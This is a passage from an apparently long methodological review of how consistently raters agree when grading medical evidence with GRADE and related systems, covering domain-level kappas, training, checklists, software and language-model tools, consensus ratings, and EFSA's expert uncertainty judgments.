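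Measured agreement within one study can vary considerably with the choice of coefficient. For the overall grades that the same 22 people gave in Berkman's ten exercises, the same percentages give a multi-rater kappa of about 0.12, compared with the AC1 of 0.20 and the ICC of 0.35.

The remaining gap is probably due partly to differences in the evidence. Mustafa and colleagues tested GRADE on quantitative syntheses, which pool results into an estimate. Only one of Berkman's ten exercises included a meta-analysis. In the others, reviewers had to assess trials that had measured an outcome in different ways, or work from p-values without confidence intervals. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2013) concluded from this study, in *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity*, that the existing instructions might be sufficient for straightforward meta-analyses of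 trials, but that agreement suffered when reviewers had to rely on qualitative judgment.

That conclusion is plausible, but only one exercise included a pooled estimate, which is too few to show how much pooling helps. In that exercise, at least 82% of reviewers chose the same score in each domain, but their overall grades varied much more, with 23% choosing high, 64% moderate and 14% low. Two reviewers picked at random would have given the same overall grade about 45% of the time. The rate was the same for the sexual side effects of antidepressants, where the evidence was four trials and two observational studies with several different measures.

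Preparation also differed. Mustafa and colleagues' raters had completed two exercises before the test. Berkman's reviewers received written instructions and AHRQ's guidance, and most had graded evidence before, but they had no common practice round. Wu and colleagues trained their GRADE group but found an ICC of only 0.38. Training may explain some of the higher agreement among Mustafa's raters, but easier evidence or greater differences between the items could also explain it.

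### Where the raters part ways

Berkman et al. and Hartling et al. both measured agreement on individual domains, but neither team asked raters to judge publication bias. Both used AHRQ's positive domain names (consistency, directness and precision), which correspond to inconsistency, indirectness and imprecision in GRADE.

| Domain | Berkman and colleagues: trials (AC1) | Berkman and colleagues: observational studies (AC1) | Hartling and colleagues: bronchiolitis | Hartling and colleagues: shoulder | Hartling and colleagues: hip fracture |
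|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.67 | 0.11 | Kappa 0.41 | 33% agreement | Kappa 0.06 |
| Inconsistency | 0.51 | 0.40 | Kappa 0.84 | Kappa 0.37 | Kappa 0.79 |
| Indirectness | 0.73 | 0.48 | 41% agreement | 100% agreement | 100% agreement |
| Imprecision | 0.23 | 0.31 | Kappa 0.18 | Kappa 0.19 | Kappa 0.21 |

The AC1 values, kappas and percentages can't be compared with each other, but agreement on imprecision is low in all five columns. Agreement on the other domains depends more on the evidence and on whether the raters had a rule to follow.

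#### Imprecision

Imprecision was also the domain that Berkman's reviewers most often called difficult, in about 18% of their judgments of trials and 15% of their judgments of observational studies. Two reviewers agreed on roughly 60% of the trial scores when choosing only between "precise" and "imprecise".

Reviewers disagreed most in three exercises. One had a single trial of 108 elderly patients with depression, which reported a statistically significant difference but no confidence interval. Half the reviewers called that evidence precise and half imprecise. The other two exercises concerned nausea from antidepressants and remission of rheumatoid arthritis. None of the trials in those two exercises found a significant difference, and 45% of reviewers chose "precise" while 55% chose "imprecise".

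Much of the difficulty lies in interpreting a finding of no difference. Suppose a trial compares two drugs and finds no significant difference in nausea. If the trial was small, one drug might still cause much more nausea than the other, but a large trial could rule out any difference that patients would care about, which is a precise and useful result. Reviewers need a confidence interval to distinguish these cases, because a p-value above 0.05 is consistent with both. One of Berkman's reviewers thought the guidance allowed a non-significant result to count as precise but could not work out when.

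When reviewers had an interval, most of them could make the distinction. The pooled result for response to the two antidepressants was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.16. The interval included 1, meaning no effect, but 82% of reviewers called the result precise. Presumably they judged that a difference of that size would not matter much. The other 18% may have used a stricter threshold or simply objected because the interval included 1.

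Hartling and colleagues had the same trouble with a meta-analysis of length of hospital stay. Its narrow confidence interval excluded any important difference between treatment and placebo, and its studies had enrolled more patients than the guideline figure of 400, but the raters were unsure whether that figure applied to evidence of no effect. They also struggled when one meta-analysis measured pain on a scale and another counted the patients who had pain, because the two could differ in precision.

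They concluded that reviewers should set a clinical decision threshold for each outcome in advance, as in the hip-fracture example at the start. This would add a step to most reviews, and some fields have no accepted threshold.

Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, cite Thornton and colleagues as finding that raters were most consistent on imprecision and risk of bias, and that indirectness required the most judgment. This contradicts the table above, which shows raters having trouble with imprecision. How often each problem occurs might explain some of the difference. Imprecision is a common reason for downgrading in Cochrane reviews and indirectness is a much rarer one, and raters can seem consistent on a common problem partly because they nearly always expect to find it.

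#### Indirectness

Two of Berkman's reviewers would have agreed on about 79% of the indirectness scores for trials, and the AC1 was 0.73. However, all the trials compared the drugs head to head, so the reviewers had little to disagree about in most exercises. A multi-rater kappa calculated from the percentages is only about 0.09.

The exercise on suicidality is more informative because the choice was less obvious. The only trial had recorded suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts and a scale score, but not suicides. Reviewers had to decide whether this was direct evidence about suicidality or indirect evidence about suicide, and 55% called it direct and 45% indirect.

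The same measure can be direct for one question and indirect for another. Hartling and colleagues treated pain as a primary outcome in their hip-fracture review but as an intermediate outcome in their shoulder review, where they mainly cared about function. They suggest deciding which outcomes are intermediate at the start of a review, so that raters do not have to decide this while grading.

Such a decision would not resolve another conflict they found, between two sets of instructions. One set counted evidence from a different population as indirect, while the other left applicability to whoever later used the evidence to make recommendations. Hartling's team avoided the problem by not rating applicability. Two teams that followed different instructions could have disagreed even if they understood the patients and the studies in the same way.

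The perfect agreement on the shoulder and hip-fracture reviews shows little about the raters' skill, because both raters called every item direct. On the bronchiolitis review, one rater called everything direct, but the other called only 41% of the assessments direct. The two were experienced colleagues at the centre that had conducted the review.

#### Risk of bias

For risk of bias, the type of study made a large difference. Berkman's AC1 fell from 0.67 for randomised trials to 0.11 for observational studies. In the second group, two reviewers agreed on about 38% of scores on a three-level scale, and the kappa implied by the percentages is −0.02. (Šuster and colleagues cite Berkman for high consistency on risk of bias. That is true only of the trials, which, as the previous section explained, all carried the same quality rating.)

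The reviewers knew whether the original team had rated an observational study "fair" or "good", but not the criteria it had used, so they could not tell whether the rating already allowed for the lack of randomisation. Some therefore started all observational evidence at high risk of bias. One would never rate observational evidence better than medium risk. Another rated any body of evidence with only one observational study as high risk, although AHRQ's guidance deals with single studies under consistency. A third thought the score should reflect the worst study in the group.

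In the two exercises that included a good-quality observational study, about a third of reviewers still chose high risk of bias. More information from the original team might have helped, so the AC1 of 0.11 partly reflects how Berkman and colleagues designed the exercises. But the reviewers also disagreed about the rules, which knowing more about the individual studies would not have resolved.

Hartling's raters knew the studies from their own reviews and had similar problems. Their kappa was 0.41 for bronchiolitis, where all 48 studies were randomised trials, but 0.06 for hip fracture, where 10 of the 75 studies were cohort studies. In the shoulder review, more than half of the studies were cohort studies and the raters agreed on 33% of assessments. For trials, the raters could carry over the result of Cochrane's bias tool fairly directly. For cohort studies, they used a scale from 0 to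 9 and had to decide which scores meant low, medium or high risk of bias.

They also questioned whether all non-randomised studies should start at the same level. They thought a prospective cohort study that controls for confounding deserved a better rating than a retrospective one that does not. GRADE's current starting levels, described in the first section, partly address this concern, but raters still have to judge how much confounding remains and how much the weaker studies affect the whole body of evidence.

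#### Inconsistency

Raters agreed more often on inconsistency, at least when they had a statistic to use. Hartling's team used I², which indicates how much the results of pooled studies vary beyond what chance would produce. They generally called evidence inconsistent if I² was above 50% and consistent if it was below 20%, and used judgment in between. Kappa was 0.84 for bronchiolitis and 0.79 for hip fracture, but only 0.37 for the shoulder review. The team reports more disagreement where there was no meta-analysis, because the raters then had to compare the size, direction and significance of the effects by eye.

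In Berkman's exercises, reviewers also agreed more when the instructions specified the answer than when they had to use judgment. Under AHRQ's instructions, consistency is "unknown" when there is only one study, and 91% to 95% of reviewers chose that rating. Reviewers had more room for judgment with five arthritis trials that compared two types of drug on a strict measure of improvement. Three trials favoured one type, one favoured the other, and the fifth did not report its figures. Here 48% of reviewers called the evidence consistent and 48% called it inconsistent.

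Raters who apply a rule such as the I² cut-off will agree even if the rule is poor. When trials are large, I² can be high even if they all find a worthwhile benefit and differ only slightly in its size. Two raters who apply the cut-off will then both call the results inconsistent, though a doctor might see no practical conflict between them.

### From domain scores to a grade

In Berkman's study, reviewers sometimes agreed on all four domains but chose different grades. The clearest case is the exercise on nausea, which had five small randomised trials, none of which found a significant difference. After reconciling their ratings, five of the 11 pairs of reviewers had identical domain scores (medium risk of bias, consistent, direct and imprecise). Three of those pairs graded the evidence as moderate, one as low and one as insufficient.

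Three more pairs differed from these five only in calling the evidence precise, and all three graded it as moderate. So some pairs gave the same grade despite disagreeing about imprecision, while others agreed about it and gave different grades. In the exercise on the strict measure of improvement in arthritis, three pairs again had identical scores in every domain, for both the trials and the observational study, but one chose moderate, one low and one insufficient.

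AHRQ let its centres combine domain scores into an overall grade using GRADE's algorithm, a numerical system of their own or a qualitative judgment, provided they explained their method. The eight pairs that described their methods varied. One reserved "high" for evidence with perfect scores in every domain, and in two pairs the members had started with different methods. A fixed rule for counting levels would have given the same grade to all the pairs with identical scores. Agreement on the overall grade was therefore harder to reach in Berkman's study than it would be under GRADE's own procedure, in which raters take off a set number of levels once they have decided how serious each problem is.

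Raters who follow GRADE's procedure can still disagree. Hartling's raters mostly started from the study design and took off one level for each domain with a problem, but they were inconsistent about how far to downgrade. They also disagreed about when to use the lowest rating. Some thought that any evidence, even a single study, deserved "low", and kept "very low" for outcomes with no evidence. GRADE's definitions allow poor evidence to be rated "very low", so these raters had merged that category with AHRQ's "insufficient".

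The reviewers' comments suggest another reason they disagreed in Berkman's study. Those who gave higher grades tended to be confident that the trials showed no difference between the treatments, while those who chose "low" or "insufficient" seemed reluctant to give a good grade to a finding of no difference. As in the hip-fracture example, the two groups may have been rating different claims. The first group asked how sure they were that the drugs were equivalent, and the second perhaps asked whether anyone had shown a difference.

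Berkman and colleagues also found no significant link, for any domain, between giving the most popular domain score and giving the most popular grade. Reviewers who had graded evidence at least five times chose the most popular grade less often than the others (46% of the time, compared with 59%). Those who had conducted more reviews also agreed less on the grade, although they agreed more on most domains. These comparisons included only 21 reviewers, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

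How much agreement is lost in the last step, when reviewers combine domain scores into a grade, depends on the measure. Two reviewers matched on about 70% of the risk-of-bias scores for trials and 79% of the indirectness scores, but on only 39% of the grades. Some of that drop is expected, because the overall scale has four categories and the domain scales have two or three. AC1 adjusts for this and still shows lower agreement on the grade than on most domains. Kappa, however, is higher for the grade (about 0.12) than for risk of bias in trials (−0.01) or indirectness (0.09). The pairs with identical domain scores but different grades are better evidence that the last step causes disagreement, because they don't depend on the choice of coefficient.

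### The kappas that reviews report for themselves

Some systematic reviews report a kappa for the two colleagues who graded their evidence, and it can be much higher than in the tests above. Sánchez-González, Navarro-López and colleagues (2023) reported 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.85 for the evidence ratings in *Efficacy of different intensities of percutaneous electrolysis for musculoskeletal pain*, their review of a treatment that passes an electric current through a needle.

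These figures are weak evidence that GRADE is reliable in general, because they come from small teams whose members can agree on rules before they start. Sánchez-González and colleagues, for example, used their own formula to turn domain judgments into a grade. One serious problem meant moderate certainty, and two or three meant low. Once their raters agreed on the domains, the formula determined the grade, so the disagreement Berkman found at this step could not arise. A different team could agree equally well using another formula and reach different grades.

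The evidence in a review may also give raters little chance to disagree about some grades. Yarar, Addis and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, graded 42 earlier reviews, 33 as very low and nine as low. A high kappa on a set like that would show that the raters could agree on which of the two lowest grades to use, but not how well they would separate moderate evidence from high, because no item received either grade.

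Selective reporting may also raise the published agreement values. Only two of the reviews that Yarar and colleagues included had formally tested agreement between reviewers with Cohen's kappa at any stage of the work. A team that calculates a poor kappa can discuss its ratings, publish the consensus and leave the kappa out. Hartling's raters worked much like an ordinary review team, with pairs of colleagues grading their own reviews. But they had set out to study agreement and published whatever they found. Their kappas for the overall grade were 0.44 and 0.18.

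A study of a related task shows how misleading a single pair can be. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, eight reviewers rated the quality of individual health-economic studies, and the researchers published the agreement for every reviewer. Each reviewer's average kappa with the other seven was between 0.07 and 0.24. The best pair reached 0.43. If those two had been the only raters, readers would have had no way of knowing how unusual they were. (They were not using GRADE, so the values themselves say nothing about its reliability.)

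Some self-reported figures are also wrong. Sánchez-González and colleagues report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.91 for deciding which records to include. For a yes-or-no decision, 91% agreement cannot produce a kappa above about 0.82, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. This error is a reason not to rely on their kappa of 0.85 for the evidence ratings, though it does not prove that figure wrong.

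Review teams do not always trust each other's grades. *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, an overview of reviews on acupuncture for swallowing problems after a stroke, did not adopt the original reviews' GRADE ratings because the researchers were concerned that the original teams might have varied in how completely and strictly they applied the system. Two of the overview's own reviewers independently graded everything again, using the same predefined criteria. Agreement between those two cannot show whether another team, using its own criteria, would have given the same grades.

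## What do training, checklists and joint decisions improve?

Organisations that grade evidence have tried to make their raters agree more often by training them, giving them checklists, handing part of the work to software, or having two raters settle on a joint grade. The best test of any of these methods is to compare raters who had the help with similar raters who did not. Few researchers have done that, so many of the figures below show how well raters agreed with help, but not how much the help improved agreement.

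### Training

The most direct test of a GRADE course is a Brazilian study, *The impact of an online course on agreement rates* (Dorneles, Stein and colleagues, 2024). It enrolled 65 methodologists and researchers in eight weeks of online lessons with a weekly live meeting. Each participant rated the evidence in two randomly assigned systematic reviews before the course and two others afterwards. Forty-eight people finished, and there was no control group.

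*O impacto de um curso online sobre a metodologia GRADE* (Dorneles, Araujo and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract on the same course, gives the results by domain. It compares participants' answers with each other and with a standard answer for each review.

| | Between raters: before | Between raters: after | With standard answer: before | With standard answer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
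| Risk of bias | 23.8% | 65.0% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Inconsistency | 39.1% | 55.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Indirectness | 38.1% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 86.8% |
| Imprecision | 38.1% | 47.8% | 68.7% | 79.5% |
| Publication bias | Not given | Not given | 69.8% | 74.4% |
| Overall grade | 31.8% | 50.0% | 34.3% | 42.5% |

The percentages for agreement between raters are probably not kappas. The abstract lists Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, as the measure for the first two columns of figures, and AC1 for the last two. But all ten percentages for agreement between raters equal a whole number divided by 20, 21, 22 or 23. For example, 31.8% is 7 out of 22, and 23.8% is 5 out of 21. Kappas would be unlikely to fit this pattern, but it would be expected if the researchers had counted the items on which raters agreed.

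If these figures are counts, they are small, and the rise for the overall grade, from 7 of 22 to perhaps 10 of 20, could easily be due to chance. The rises for risk of bias (5 of 21 to 13 of 20) and indirectness (8 of 21 to 16 of 20) are harder to explain by chance.

Participants also became stricter. Before the course, 55% rated down the overall certainty, and afterwards 78% did. This shift alone can raise simple percent agreement. Two people who rated down at random 55% of the time would agree on that decision about 51% of the time, and at 78% they would agree about 66% of the time. So part of the gain may come from a shared habit of rating down. The habit may be a good one, since agreement with the standard answer also rose, but after eight weeks of GRADE participants still often gave a different overall grade from the standard one.

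Without a control group, the rise in agreement may have causes other than the course. Everyone had more practice the second time. Agreement would also have risen without anyone learning anything if the "before" figures include the 17 people who dropped out and those people were the weaker raters. After the course, more participants explained their judgments on risk of bias, inconsistency and imprecision. This is useful regardless of how well the raters agreed, because it lets a reader check the judgments.

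Whether people learn GRADE online or in person may not matter much. *Similar Outcomes of Web-Based and Face-to-Face Training of the GRADE Approach* (2023) reports a randomised trial comparing the two. Both groups received training, so the trial can't show how much better raters perform with training than without it.

The largest effect of training is on the assessment of bias in individual trials, a step that feeds into GRADE. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, pairs of inexperienced raters used the original version of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool after either minimal or standardised training. Agreement within the minimally trained pairs ranged from a kappa of 0.00 for blinding of outcome assessors to 0.38 for allocation concealment, compared with 0.93 to 1.00 within the pairs with standardised training. The difference was statistically significant for every item (p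 < 0.001).

This study did have a comparison group, and the gap between the groups was very large. But it measured agreement between people who had received the same instruction. Trial reports often describe blinding or concealment vaguely, and a kappa of 1.00 on such items suggests that the training gave raters a rule for doubtful cases. Raters taught a different rule might agree just as well with each other but disagree with this group. Cochrane has since revised the tool, and the gain may not carry over to the new version, RoB 2, or to ROBINS-I, which requires difficult judgments about confounding in non-randomised studies.

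How much training can help with GRADE itself probably depends on why the raters disagree. Berkman and colleagues thought that some of their reviewers had considered problems under the wrong domain, a mistake that training can correct. Training can also get raters to use the same threshold for imprecision, but someone has to choose the threshold first. The trial by Wu and colleagues showed that training does not guarantee a good result.

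### Checklists

A checklist replaces a broad question, such as whether the risk of bias is serious, with several narrower ones. Meader and colleagues wrote a 30-item checklist for meta-analyses of randomised trials. Seven reviewers at a British centre for systematic reviews tested it on 29 published meta-analyses, two working independently on each. The reviewers had 2 to 10 years of experience with systematic reviews, but six of the seven had no formal training or experience in GRADE.

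Kappa was above 0.60 for 22 of the 30 items, or roughly the 70% that Meader and colleagues report. Here are some of the results:

| Checklist item | Weighted kappa (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Size of I² | 1 |
| Median sample size | 1 |
| Whether the pooled interval is compatible with both benefit and harm | 1 |
| Random sequence generation | 0.89 (0.69 to 1) |
| Allocation concealment | 0.69 (0.29 to 1) |
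| Overlap of confidence intervals | 0.50 (0.17 to 0.77) |
| More than 80% of participants in the analysis | 0.44 (0.07 to 0.81) |
| Consistent reporting of the outcome | 0.25 (0 to 0.61) |
| No other biases | 0.20 (0 to 0.62) |
| Applicable populations | Below chance |
| Applicable interventions | Below chance |

Raters agreed perfectly on 12 items, mostly facts they could read directly from the page, such as the value of I² or the number of studies. They agreed much less when they had to judge whether something was good enough.

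The two results below chance may partly reflect the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low even though raters usually agree. Suppose each rater thought that the population was inapplicable in two of the 29 reviews, but they picked different reviews. They would agree on 25 of 29 (86%), and kappa would be about −0.07. Meader and colleagues don't report percent agreement for these items, so the raters may have disagreed often or only a few times. Meader and colleagues also suggest that the raters, who worked alone on reviews from many fields, may not have known exactly which patients the evidence was supposed to apply to. A real review team could have discussed that beforehand.

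The study does not show that the checklist improved agreement, because nobody rated the same reviews without it. Comparing its kappas with those in earlier GRADE studies wouldn't help much either, because "What is the I²?" is easier to answer than "Is the inconsistency serious?", and a rater who has answered the first question still has to answer the second.

A checklist moves this judgment elsewhere in the process, partly to the people who write the checklist. Where GRADE's guidance was vague, Meader and colleagues had to decide what counted as a high I² or a high dropout rate. Raters who use these cut-offs will agree more often, but only because they have all accepted the same opinion.

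The raters in this study agreed partly because one researcher chose the population, treatment, comparison and outcome for each review before they began. Without that step, two raters might have assessed different outcomes from the same review.

Raters can give the same checklist answers and still disagree on the final rating. In the hip-fracture example from the first section, the interval ran from 42 fewer admissions per 1,000 to 3 fewer. Both raters would answer that this interval is compatible with benefit but not harm. One of them would still think that a reduction of 3 per 1,000 is too small to matter and would rate down for imprecision. The checklist has no separate item for the smallest reduction that matters, and no rule for how many levels to rate down once raters have found a problem.

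### Software

The same research group then wrote a program to do the final step, calculating the grade from raters' checklist answers (Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues, 2015, *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*). The program uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked questions with a probability attached to each link. It calculates how probable it is that each domain has no limitations, serious limitations or very serious ones, then combines those probabilities to find the most likely grade.

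Two people who used the program independently on the earlier set of meta-analyses agreed closely. Weighted kappa was 0.79 for the overall grade (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.93) and 1 for both risk of bias and imprecision. The weights were quadratic, so ratings one level apart counted as mostly in agreement.

Part of this agreement arose because the program gave little or no weight to questions on which people disagreed. The two users differed widely on whether populations and interventions were applicable, yet kappa for indirectness overall was 0.69. Llewellyn and colleagues explain that the program gave most of the weight in that domain to surrogate outcomes, which the users could identify reliably. Similarly, low agreement on selective reporting and other biases did not affect the risk-of-bias rating. A program can always produce agreement by discounting disputed questions, even if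 those questions are important.

In a second test, a reviewer who had never used GRADE ran the program on 15 Cochrane reviews in mental health, and a long-standing member of the GRADE Working Group graded the same reviews by hand. They agreed on the overall grade for only 3 of the 15 reviews (weighted kappa 0.11).

Llewellyn and colleagues then changed how the program handled inconsistency and unclear reporting. The number of matching grades rose to 8 and kappa to 0.35 (the paper gives the lower end of the confidence interval as 0.09 in one place and −0.09 in another). Even these results probably overstate the agreement, because they made the changes after seeing the expert's ratings and tested the program on the same 15 reviews.

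The program was usually stricter than the expert, partly because it added up small doubts that he left out. In a simplified example, each of the five domains independently has a 20% chance of a serious problem. A human rater would probably call each domain "not serious" and leave the grade at high. But the chance that at least one domain has a serious problem is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so a program that tracks the probabilities would favour a lower grade. The human isn't obviously right here, but GRADE raters are supposed to make a yes-or-no decision in each domain, and the program was supposed to reproduce GRADE.

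The kappa of 0.79 showed only that two people who entered similar answers into the same formula got similar grades. A program that graded everything as "low" would also be perfectly consistent. Wide use of the formula could even do harm, because every panel that relied on it would make the same mistakes, and comparing the panels would not reveal them.

Later programs work directly from the reviews. Šuster and colleagues trained one on 13,440 graded bodies of evidence from Cochrane reviews. Its F1 score was 0.5 for choosing among the four grades and 0.74 for separating high or moderate evidence from low or very low. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the program's calls are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The program did reasonably well on risk of bias and imprecision but scored only 0.3 to 0.4 on the other three domains, mainly because reviewers seldom downgrade for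 them, so it had few examples to learn from.

Oliveira dos Santos, Belo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward automating GRADE classification*, tested URSE, a program that applies fixed rules to an adapted version of GRADE. On 115 Cochrane reviews, it gave the same grade as human evaluators 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Its accuracy was high for the number of participants (0.97), the methodological quality of the review (0.98) and I² (0.90), but lower for risk of bias (0.73). If the errors were independent, the program would get all four parts right for about 62% of reviews, which is close to its overall agreement. Most of the disagreement therefore probably came from risk of bias, the part that requires the most judgment. They recommend combining URSE with human evaluation and advise against full automation.

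Recent studies of large language models have focused on risk of bias in single trials, which informs only one of GRADE's domains. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, published in March 2026, compared ChatGPT o3, Gemini Flash 2.0, DeepSeek v3 and Grok 3 with a human reference standard. Their kappas were 0.27 to 0.39 on the original Cochrane tool and 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2, where all four confidence intervals included zero. Newer models have since replaced these four and may do better.

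*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that the model agreed with human reviewers on overall risk of bias much more often than some pairs of humans agree with each other, but less often than the best pairs, which agree roughly 80% of the time.

A model's apparent accuracy also depends on which human judgments it is compared with. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared models' RoB 2 judgments with two sets of human judgments. For the overall bias in estimating the effect of being assigned to a treatment, the models matched Cochrane's published judgments 57.5% of the time and those of the study's own reviewers 65% of the time. For selective reporting, they matched 73.8% and 93.8% of the time. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the differences must come from disagreement between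 the two groups of humans.

Disagreement between humans also limits how well any program can score. In Wu's trial, the reliability of a single rater was 0.38. At that level, even a program that always gave the average grade of a very large group of raters would have a correlation of only about 0.62 (the square root of 0.38) with one rater's grades. Low agreement with one expert therefore doesn't prove that a program is bad, and researchers need to know how often a second expert would have agreed with the first to judge that.

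### Joint decisions

To find out whether the consensus ratings that Cochrane recommends are more reliable, researchers have to compare the joint grades of different pairs.

Berkman's reviewers worked in 11 pairs of colleagues. The two colleagues had already chosen the same overall grade about 46% of the time, and otherwise they had to settle on one, almost always by discussion. Discussion made the grades neither consistently stricter nor more lenient. These are the AC1 values before and after the pairs reconciled their ratings:

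| Domain | Trials: individuals | Trials: pairs | Observational studies: individuals | Observational studies: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Inconsistency | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Indirectness | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Imprecision | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Agreement rose in seven of the eight comparisons, and Berkman and colleagues conclude that reconciliation is a critical step in scoring domains. Each gain is uncertain, because the study had only 11 pairs and at most ten exercises. For example, the interval for the pairs runs from 0.17 to 0.77 for imprecision in trials.

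But agreement on the overall grade hardly improved. AC1 rose from 0.20 to 0.24 across all ten exercises, and from 0.22 to 0.30 in the four that contained only trials. The most likely reason is that pairs used different methods to turn domain scores into a grade. Agreeing on a method within a pair doesn't improve agreement with a pair at another centre that chose a different one.

The study by Mustafa and colleagues seems to support two opposite conclusions about consensus ratings. Mustafa and colleagues report in their abstract that reliability did not improve when pairs gave a consensus rating. Meader and colleagues, describing the same study, write that members of the GRADE Working Group agreed better when one pair's consensus was compared with another's.

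Both statements can be true if they use different baselines. As the previous section explained, Mustafa's published figures of 0.66 and 0.72 "for two individual raters" almost certainly measure the reliability of the average of two ratings. The values for one rater are about 0.49 and 0.56. Meader and colleagues call the agreement between individuals "moderate", which means 0.41 to 0.60 on the scale they use. The single-rater values fall within that range, but 0.66 and 0.72 are above it. So Meader and colleagues were probably comparing consensus with one person's rating, while Mustafa and colleagues were comparing it with the average of two.

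On this reading, a consensus between two experienced raters is more reliable than one rater's grade, but no more reliable than the average of two grades from people who never spoke to each other. (Meader and colleagues thought the benefit was less clear for inexperienced raters.)

The trial by Wu and colleagues also suggests that consensus between two raters improves reliability about as much as averaging their separate ratings would. The single-rater ICC for GRADE was 0.38, from which the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 2 × 0.38 / 1.38 = 0.55 for the average of two raters. Pairs who reached consensus had an ICC of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.65). With CHIMERAS, the rival system, pairs had an ICC of 0.78 compared with a predicted 0.70, but the confidence interval (0.69 to 0.84) includes the predicted value.

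Most of the gain in reliability seems to come from having a second opinion, and little from the discussion. Discussion can still catch a misread table, and it produces a grade on the scale with reasons attached, which averaging "moderate" and "low" does not. But the second opinion only helps if it is independent. If the junior rater looks at the senior rater's grades before starting, the team will report excellent agreement but gain almost nothing from the extra work.

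### What the extra work costs

Meader's reviewers, most of them new to GRADE, took a median of 30 minutes (range 15 to 90) to assess one outcome with the checklist. Šuster and colleagues cite the same median for professional reviewers with several years of experience. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the checklist was the reason Meader's reviewers were about as fast.

At 30 minutes per outcome, one rater would need four and a half hours to rate nine outcomes, the maximum that Meader and colleagues say GRADE recommends. A second rater would need another four and a half hours, plus time for discussion. This is a small part of the whole review, which Šuster says can take 1,000 hours. Assessing bias in the individual trials takes longer. It requires more than 20 minutes per study, or more than 16 hours for a review with 48 trials. This is presumably why so many developers have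 tried to automate bias assessment first.

Network meta-analyses take longer to grade. In Minozzi's study, raters needed a median of up to eight hours for one network with GRADE. Battain, Lamiani and colleagues (2026), in *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA*, asked the 13 assessors from that study open-ended questions about the work, once after they had used GRADE and once after they had used CINeMA, which automates part of the process. All 13 had taken a course on network meta-analysis; six had used GRADE before and two had used CINeMA.

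The survey counted comments, so one assessor could contribute several. Assessors made 18 comments about the length of the GRADE process and none about CINeMA's. They also made 24 comments about needing more methodological knowledge for GRADE, compared with 10 for CINeMA. They found imprecision conceptually difficult because they had to judge it against a minimal important difference. Raters in the earlier GRADE studies also disagreed often about imprecision.

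CINeMA was fast, but it drew 18 comments about technical problems, such as files that would not upload. Some assessors also did not understand how it reached its results. GRADE's slow, manual steps made mistakes easier to notice, and one assessor wrote that they "can help you actually understand what you are doing".

The automation did not reliably make CINeMA's users agree either, as their near-zero agreement on the large stroke network showed.

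## How closely do food-safety assessors agree when they judge uncertainty?

Researchers have tested GRADE by giving many raters the same evidence and counting how often they choose the same grade. EFSA does not appear to have tested its own assessors this way. Before adopting its uncertainty guidance, it ran a year-long trial to see whether panels could use it, but the trial did not test whether two groups using the guidance would reach the same probability. The best evidence on agreement comes from an EFSA opinion that published its experts' separate answers and an exercise in which dozens of assessors rated the same toxicity studies.

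### What EFSA's trial tested

Ten panels applied the draft guidance to 13 case studies in a trial that began in April 2016. EFSA ran four training sessions that year, and from March to May 2017 it analysed the impact of the guidance. A survey of the working groups covered the time and resources they needed, the value of the results for risk assessment, and possible consequences for outside parties. A workshop on the results in June 2017 was attended by 72 assessors and risk managers (the officials who decide what to do about a risk).

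The case studies took extra time and effort, but EFSA concluded that they made its assessments more transparent. EFSA's *New uncertainty approach to make advice ‘more transparent and robust’* adds that risk managers in plant health, where panels already analysed uncertainty explicitly, had given positive feedback. EFSA's accounts of the trial cover feasibility and acceptance but give no coefficient of agreement between assessors. The design probably could not have produced one, because each case study seems to have had a single working group and so no second answer to compare.

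The trial gave EFSA a reason to measure agreement. Benford and colleagues report that people raised concerns about putting numbers on uncertainty, many about the role of expert judgment. EFSA's Scientific Committee replied that verbal expressions are ambiguous and tend to imply value judgments, and that many decisions need a quantitative comparison anyway. Those are good arguments for using numbers, but they aren't evidence that different experts would choose similar ones.

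EFSA does not seem to have tested how closely assessors agree since then. Its *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* lists later milestones, including guidance on communication in 2019, a training workshop with risk managers in 2021 and a tutorial in 2023, but no such test.

### From separate judgments to one statement

EFSA's working groups often collect the data such a test would need. Experts usually judge the question alone, then discuss their answers and agree on a joint statement. For *Microbiological safety of aged meat* (2023), five experts separately stated how certain they were that each of five statements was correct, then reached a consensus at a meeting. For *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects* (2020), six experts separately estimated how much a safety margin for German adults would change if every source of uncertainty were resolved.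 The same six and another toxicologist then developed consensus judgments.

Readers who see only the consensus cannot tell how much the experts initially disagreed. For example, *Welfare of horses during killing for purposes other than slaughter* (2025) reports a consensus of 66–100% certainty that at least 99% of horses stunned with a suitable captive bolt are unconscious. Every expert may have chosen that range at the start, or some may have been nearly sure while others had serious doubts.

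The answer options can also hide disagreement. In *Welfare of broilers on farm*, experts chose from three ranges that all ended at 100%, so each wider range contained the narrower ones. An expert who chose 90–100% could therefore accept a consensus of 66–100% without contradicting their own judgement. None of the ranges suited an expert who thought a conclusion was probably false.

EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* requires assessors to document how they used expert judgment and to state the overall result, along with any uncertainty they could not quantify. It does not require them to report how much the experts' judgments differed.

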